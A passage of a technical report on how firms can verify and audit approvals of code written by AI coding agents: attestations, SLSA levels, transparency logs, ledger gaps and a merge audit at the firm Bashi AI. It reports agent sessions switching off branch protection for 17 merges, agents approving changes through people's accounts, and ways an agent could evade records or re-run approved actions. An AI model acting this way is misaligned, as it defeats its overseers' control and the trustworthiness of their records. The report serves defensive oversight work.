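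The proof needs a reproducible build and a compiler T that compiles S correctly. T may have other faults, as long as it does not insert the same hidden changes as A. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The same independence of error matters for AI reviewers, and it is also doubtful for compilers if one agent has worked on both.

A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so people still have to read S to check for a visible trapdoor. The test also covers only the compiler, so a tool that runs afterwards, such as strip, needs its own check.

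### Remote attestation

Even if the firm has a sound copy of the gateway, the server may be running something else. Remote attestation uses a chip in the server to provide evidence about this. The chip holds a private key that its manufacturer has certified, and it records a digest m of the software the machine loads. A checker elsewhere sends a fresh random value n, and the chip returns

σ = Sign(chip's key, n ‖ m)

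The checker verifies σ and compares m with the digest of the reviewed gateway. The random value prevents the server from reusing an old answer.

This shows that a genuine chip recently reported digest m, but not that the software is free of bugs or that nobody has exploited one since the machine started. The checker also needs to know that payment requests go to the same machine, which the signed statement can show by including the key that secures the connection. The firm also has to trust the chip's design and manufacturer.

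The digest is informative only if someone can connect it to source code, which usually requires a reproducible build. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software for such protected hardware, distinguishes builds that are identical bit for bit from builds that only behave the same. Attestation needs identical bits, because programs that behave the same still have different digests if they differ by one byte.

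If a build is not reproducible, attestation can cover the build machine instead. The hardware signs a statement that connects the source and tools to the finished program. *Kettle* (2026) develops such attested builds and notes that many production builds are not deterministic. The checker no longer has to repeat the build, but has to trust the hardware that signed the statement. The statement would still be valid if a corrupted compiler had produced a corrupted program.

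### Assumptions that no technique removes

A firm can use all of these defences and still depend on five assumptions:

- People whom no agent controlled chose the first keys and the first policy, and checked them.
- Too few key holders are dishonest, deceived or compromised at any one time to meet the k-of-n rule.
- The inventory of what agents can reach is complete, and every path to the protected action goes through the gate.
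- The hardware and tools that the firm uses to check everything else do not share a hidden fault with what they check.
- Nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same digest.

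## Records that show who approved what

An auditor or a customer usually arrives months after an approval, when nobody can still inspect what the agents could reach that day. The outsider has only the records, and the firm under examination often keeps them. To check a past approval of a code change, the outsider needs

- the actor: which account or key approved, and which one proposed the change;
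- the object: which repository and branch the change went into;
- the revision: a digest of the exact version that the actor approved;
- the time of the approval, of each test run and of the merge;
- the rule in force: how many approvals and which checks the gate required on that day;
- a signature that ties the other five together.

If an approval record doesn't identify the revision that was reviewed, the approval may belong to an earlier version of the code. If it omits the approval rule, an outsider can't tell whether one approval was enough. If it isn't signed, anyone who can edit the database can change the rest of the record.

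### An in-toto attestation

An attestation is a signed statement that a named party performed a named step on a named object. One common format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording how software is made. Its *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a specification for securing the software supply chain, recommends putting the statement in a signed envelope called DSSE. If Ben approves the late-fee change that Ada's agent wrote, an attestation of that approval could contain the following.

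| Part | Content in this example | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The repository's name and the digest of the approved version | Object and revision |
| Predicate type | "Code review" | How to read the predicate |
| Predicate | Ben's account, the verdict, the time, the branch and a digest of the rules in force | Actor, time and rule |
| Envelope | A signature over everything above | Whose key signed, and that nothing has changed since |

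If someone alters the verdict or attaches the statement to another version, verification fails. The documentation of the security tool DevGuard compares the format to a letter in a sealed envelope, which shows who sealed it and that nobody has opened it, whatever the letter contains. A false statement with a valid signature therefore also passes verification.

The attestation's value as evidence also depends on whose key signed it. If the code platform signed it, the attestation is evidence that the platform recorded an approval from Ben's account. If Ben signed it with a passkey on his phone, the outsider no longer has to trust the platform's database about the approval, but does have to know that the key is Ben's.

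An attestation does not cover later events. Suppose Ben withdraws his approval an hour later, and the platform signs a second statement to record this. If the firm hands over only the first statement, the document is genuine, but the auditor is misled into thinking the approval still stands. The auditor needs all the reviews of a change to determine which one counted.

### Two trusted persons under SLSA

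SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a producer should be able to show about its software. The current version, 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025, added a track for source code. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels:

1. The team keeps its code in a version control system.
2. The platform preserves the full history and issues signed records of how each version came about.
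3. The platform continuously enforces the team's own rules on its protected branches.
4. Two trusted persons agree to every change before it enters a protected branch.

SLSA (April 2025) explained that two-party review became the highest level because a project with a single maintainer can't easily provide it. Such a project can still reach Level 3.

Under SLSA, a "trusted person" is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Two trusted persons, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, must agree on the final version of a change. Their agreement applies to one context, such as a particular branch, so reviewed code that moves to another branch generally needs another review.

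If Ada's agent opens a pull request from its own account, the uploader isn't a trusted person, so two people have to review the change. If the agent opens the same pull request through Ada's account, a platform that counts accounts will treat Ada as the first person and require only Ben's review. A team that wants to reach Level 4 with the fewest reviewers therefore has a reason to leave its agents on people's accounts, which makes the record less accurate. SLSA requires two people's agreement, so Ada should count only if she agreed to the change.

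SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. The exemption is meant for tools such as Dependabot, which updates third-party packages. The definition covers the robot's code but not the text it reads, so a coding agent might meet it even though anyone who can write to the agent's context can change what it does.

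SLSA is stricter than most audits about interruptions. If a version enters a branch while a control is off, the control's continuity restarts from a later version. Bashi AI's ten-second settings change on 29 September would have been enough to restart it.

Customers can check a version's level in a summary attestation. It contains the version's digest, the verifier's name, the time, the policy, the result and the level reached, but not the reviewers' names. The evidence behind it is in separate provenance records, whose format SLSA leaves to each platform. A customer who sees only the summary has to trust the issuer about everything else. The specification is also slightly inconsistent, because its list of levels a summary may report stops at 3.

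### Hash chains and transparency logs

A single attestation doesn't show whether others are missing. A hash-chained ledger, such as gittuf's log, makes some gaps visible because each record includes the digest of the one before:

dᵢ = SHA-256(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record and dᵢ is the digest stored in the next record. If someone edits, removes or reorders an old record, every later digest stops matching. But a person or agent who controls the whole ledger can recompute all the later digests after an edit. Someone can also cut off the last few records without breaking the chain. The firm can guard against both by regularly giving the latest digest to an outsider, such as its auditor. This does not protect records added since the last handover.

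Transparency logs apply the same idea to records that many outsiders want to check. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, runs a public one. Signing an attestation with it usually works like this:

1. The signer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub.
2. A certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a fresh public key.
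3. The signer signs the attestation and discards the private key.
4. The log adds an entry with the signature and certificate and returns evidence that the entry is in the log.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until one digest, the root, covers everything. With four entries whose digests are d₁ to d₄, and H as the hash function,

root = H(H(d₁ ‖ d₂) ‖ H(d₃ ‖ d₄))

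To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies d₄ and H(d₁ ‖ d₂), and the verifier recomputes the root. The number of digests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. A company that merged 30,000 changes a day would add about 11 million entries a year, and proving that one of them is in the log would take 24 digests. In a simple hash chain, a verifier who holds only the latest digest would need every record added after the entry being checked.

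A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, so the operator can't quietly delete an old approval. The operator could still show different logs to different people, who would notice only by comparing roots. Independent parties therefore keep copies of the roots.

The log also lets Ben look for signatures that someone else made in his name. If an agent uses his logged-in account to sign an approval, the entry appears under his identity. Ben can detect it as long as he checks and the agent can't suppress the alert. He can do so only after the approval is signed, so the log doesn't replace a gate. A public log also reveals who approved what and when, but a company that keeps its log private gives up some outside scrutiny.

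TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a system that generates code from a request, runs the agreed checks and uses in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore to sign a record of how it produced the result. A configurable number of people must approve before a merge, and their approvals become part of the recorded evidence. As elsewhere, these approvals show that people approved the merge only if an AI agent can't use those people's identities.

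### Records that were never written

None of these techniques can protect a record that never reached the ledger. Jing measured how often this can happen by accident. In Jing's gate, each action should leave four records: the decision, the execution, a receipt and a closing entry. All four were always present when the benchmark ran one action at a time, but some records disappeared without an error message when several programs wrote to the ledger at once. The last column below is calculated by assuming that each record is equally likely to disappear, independently of the others.

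| Programs writing at once | Records lost | Chance that all four records of an action survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 67% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 37% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 22% |

Jing also found 12 torn lines, which the software skipped silently when it read the ledger. A separate check has to count such lines, or nobody learns that the ledger is incomplete.

A hash chain might not have revealed the losses. If two programs read the same last digest and the second overwrites the first one's record, the remaining chain is still valid but is missing an approval. Tamper evidence covers only what is in the ledger, so an auditor who relies on it also needs evidence that every record was added.

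Missing records can weaken the gate as well as the audit. Jing's gate uses the ledger to check whether an approval has already been used. If the record of its use is lost, the approval may look unused, and the agent could run the action again. An agent that can start many sessions could also raise the loss rate deliberately by making them all write at once.

Jing fixed the problem by using a file lock, so that only one program writes at a time, and by forcing each record onto the disk before continuing. No records were lost in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which seems acceptable for a record used to decide whether money may be sent out.

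The gate should also write the record before it acts. If the machine fails in between, the ledger shows an approved payment that was never sent, which the bookkeeper can resolve. If the gate acts first, the same failure leaves a payment with no record. An agent that can fill the disk could cause such a failure on purpose, so the gate should not act when it can't write the record.

To detect gaps afterwards, an auditor can compare the ledger with a list that somebody else keeps:

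unexplained payments = payments on the bank statement − payments in the approval ledger

Manji checked the history of Bashi AI's main branch against the list of merged pull requests, since every change should have come from one. Seven changes had reached the branch directly, all in the first two days, while the team was setting up the repository.

### The core gate property

With complete records, an outsider can test whether each merge followed the rule without relying on the platform to have enforced it. Manji defines a "core gate property" for this purpose. For a pull request by account u, with final version h and merge time t, the test runs as follows:

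1. Collect the reviews that accounts other than u submitted before t. Keep only each reviewer's latest, and discard any that is not an approval or that the platform has since dismissed.
2. Set *approved* to true if one of the remaining approvals names h.
3. Collect every run of the required check on h that started before t. If there are none, set *checked* to false.
4. Otherwise take the run that started last. Set *checked* to true if it succeeded and finished before t.
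5. The merge satisfies the property if *approved* ∧ *checked*.

Step 3 requires the result of every attempt at the check, but GitHub's interface returns only the latest by default. If the team merged despite a failed check and a later rerun passed, the default response would omit the failure.

The table applies the test to two pull requests that Bashi AI merged on 14 October 2026. Times are in UTC.

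| | Pull request 1337 | Pull request 1344 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into | Main branch | Another pull request's branch |
| Merge time, t | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Approval by another account | 17:51:59, for the final version | Between 17:05 and 17:15, for an earlier version |
| Last check run started before t | Started 18:06:05, passed 18:06:30 | None (the first started at 17:27:29) |
| *Approved* | True | False |
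| *Checked* | True | False |
| Core gate property | Satisfied | Not satisfied |

Both belonged to a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the branch of the one below. An agent session merged the stack from the top down, making seven merges in 58 seconds. It merged 1345 into 1344's branch, which gave 1344 a new final version, and merged 1344 nine seconds later. The engineer's approval was recorded against the old version, and tests on the new one didn't start until ten and a half minutes after 1344 was merged.

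Those tests later passed and the old approval stayed on the page, so anyone who opened pull request 1344 the next day would have seen an approval and a passing check. Only the versions and times show that neither applied to the merge.

### Exceptions at Bashi AI

Manji ran the test on all merges except automatic updates of outside software. It took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough to repeat on a schedule.

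| Period and destination | Merges | Satisfied the property |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, production branch | 3 | 3 |
| Enforced, stack branches | 7 | 1 |

In the enforced period, 267 of 273 merges satisfied the property. The six exceptions all came from the stack that the agent folded together. They broke no rule, because the team had chosen to protect only the main and production branches. The combined change then went through the full gate as pull request 1337. GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval of 1337 because the final version had changed, so the engineer had to approve it again. That last approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. The record can't show whether the engineer reviewed the combined change as closely as the individual changes.

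The setup period mostly predates the rule. The required check had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 merges had no approval from another account, and 22 had such approval only for an earlier version.

The 18 exceptions in the transition period are more serious. One was a merge into a stack branch, and the other 17 were the merges into protected branches for which agent sessions had switched off enforcement.

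Four of the 18 also lacked a passing check, although the team's log recorded them as passing. A script had read the pull request's combined status after somebody reran a failed job, instead of the result of the required check on the final version. Three of the four had failed that check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. Because enforcement was off, the script was the only remaining safeguard. Signing and hash-chaining the log would have made later changes to the four entries detectable, but would not have shown that they were false when written. Manji found them by going back to the check results. The script now reads the required check directly.

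On a protected branch with enforcement on, the property should hold automatically, so the result of 263 out of 263 mainly confirms that GitHub applied its settings. The test is useful for finding merges that enforcement did not cover. It relies on GitHub's database for every account, version and time, and a customer without access to the private repository can't run it. Manji suggests that a rerun by one of the engineers would be stronger evidence.

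The weakest part of Bashi AI's record is the evidence of which rules were in force at a given time. GitHub shows the current protection settings but not past ones. Without the audit log, Manji had to reconstruct the history from session transcripts and from the change log, which agents had helped to write. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so most of that evidence would have been gone if Manji had started the study two months later.

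### What the approver read and decided

Even a perfect record of this kind identifies only the account or key that gave the approval. All 263 merges into the main branch satisfied the property, including the 71 whose only valid approval came from an agent session. Even a signature from a key that only the person can use doesn't prove that the person saw the action, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, and no signature shows that the person thought about it.

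In Manji's survey, two engineers rated how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line in pull requests that agents had built. One answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. The first said that approving a pull request again after a routine update took close to no effort, yet GitHub records that approval the same way as one that took hours.

A long written comment is also poor evidence that the reviewer read the changes. The engineer who approved the eight pull requests in the stack did so within about ten minutes and left a comment of 459 to 870 characters on each. One engineer reports that review agents draft such comments.

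An approval can also record a decision that the reviewer didn't make. On 16 October, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that the team first fix a figure that could otherwise pass as valid. The engineer wrote the condition in the approval text, which the gate doesn't check, so both pull requests merged without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead, because the gate treats a conditional approval as a full one.

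### An auditor's questions under SOC 2

SOC 2 audits currently use the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). According to Manji, criterion CC8.1 calls for an organisation to authorise, test, approve and implement system changes in a controlled way, but doesn't prescribe review by two people. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, summarises the AICPA's revised guidance as requiring that nobody can approve or test their own work.

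The table follows Manji's list of the questions an auditor could ask about a change.

| Question | Evidence on GitHub | What it leaves open | Record to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Account, verdict and time of each review | Whether a person or an agent decided | Separate accounts for agents, and who made each decision |
| Did the team merge the version that the reviewer approved? | Version named in the approval, and final version | How well the approval covers a change built from a stack | Destination of every merge, and an approval of the combined version |
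| Did the required tests pass first? | Version, start, end and result of each run | Which tests the check contained at the time | A dated list of the tests behind the check |
| Did anything bypass the process? | Current protection settings | Past settings, and merges into unprotected branches | Every settings change, with its time, author and reason |
| Who merged it? | Account and time | Whether a person, a script or an agent did it, and on whose instruction | The session or script, and the instruction |

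The third row matters even for pull request 1337. A week earlier, the team had split its tests into parallel jobs, and the required check became a short job that starts once the others have finished. The check kept its old name, so an auditor who sees "test: passed" on two dates can't tell from the name that the check changed in between.

For most of these additions, a signed log that the platform or gate writes automatically is enough. The decision in the first row needs stronger evidence. If an agent can write "approved on the lead's instruction" into a review, that sentence is only the agent's claim, and so is any session number it supplies. Manji concludes that a decision record counts as evidence only if it arrives through a channel the agent can't use, such as an approval from an identity that no agent holds.

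The phone approval in ASU is one such channel. For a code change, the gate could send Ben's phone the destination branch and digests of the final version and the current rules. Ben would state what he had examined, choose a verdict and sign all of it with his passkey. The gate would then add the signed receipt to a log whose latest digest the auditor also holds. Ben's statement about what he examined could still be untrue, but it would be his own, and he could be asked about it.

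Approvals given after the fact need their own category. Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval. The record has to keep the original time of each approval so that a late one can't be mistaken for an early one.

A clean SOC 2 report may also cover less than a customer assumes. Zeltser points out in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that the audited organisation chooses the auditor and decides which systems the report covers. At Bashi AI, Manji expects the audit to sample changes that reached production. That would leave out the six stack merges but include 43 of the 71 merges that rested on an agent's approval, and an auditor would probably think the technical lead had approved those. Manji plans to disclose them in the system description, where a firm explains how its controls work. No auditor has yet assessed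 the evidence.

A draft update to the SOC 2 criteria adds guidance on AI governance and the risks of automated decision-making, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA is also revising the rules for system descriptions, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). Until both updates are final, firms like Bashi AI have to decide for themselves how to describe an approval that an agent submitted.
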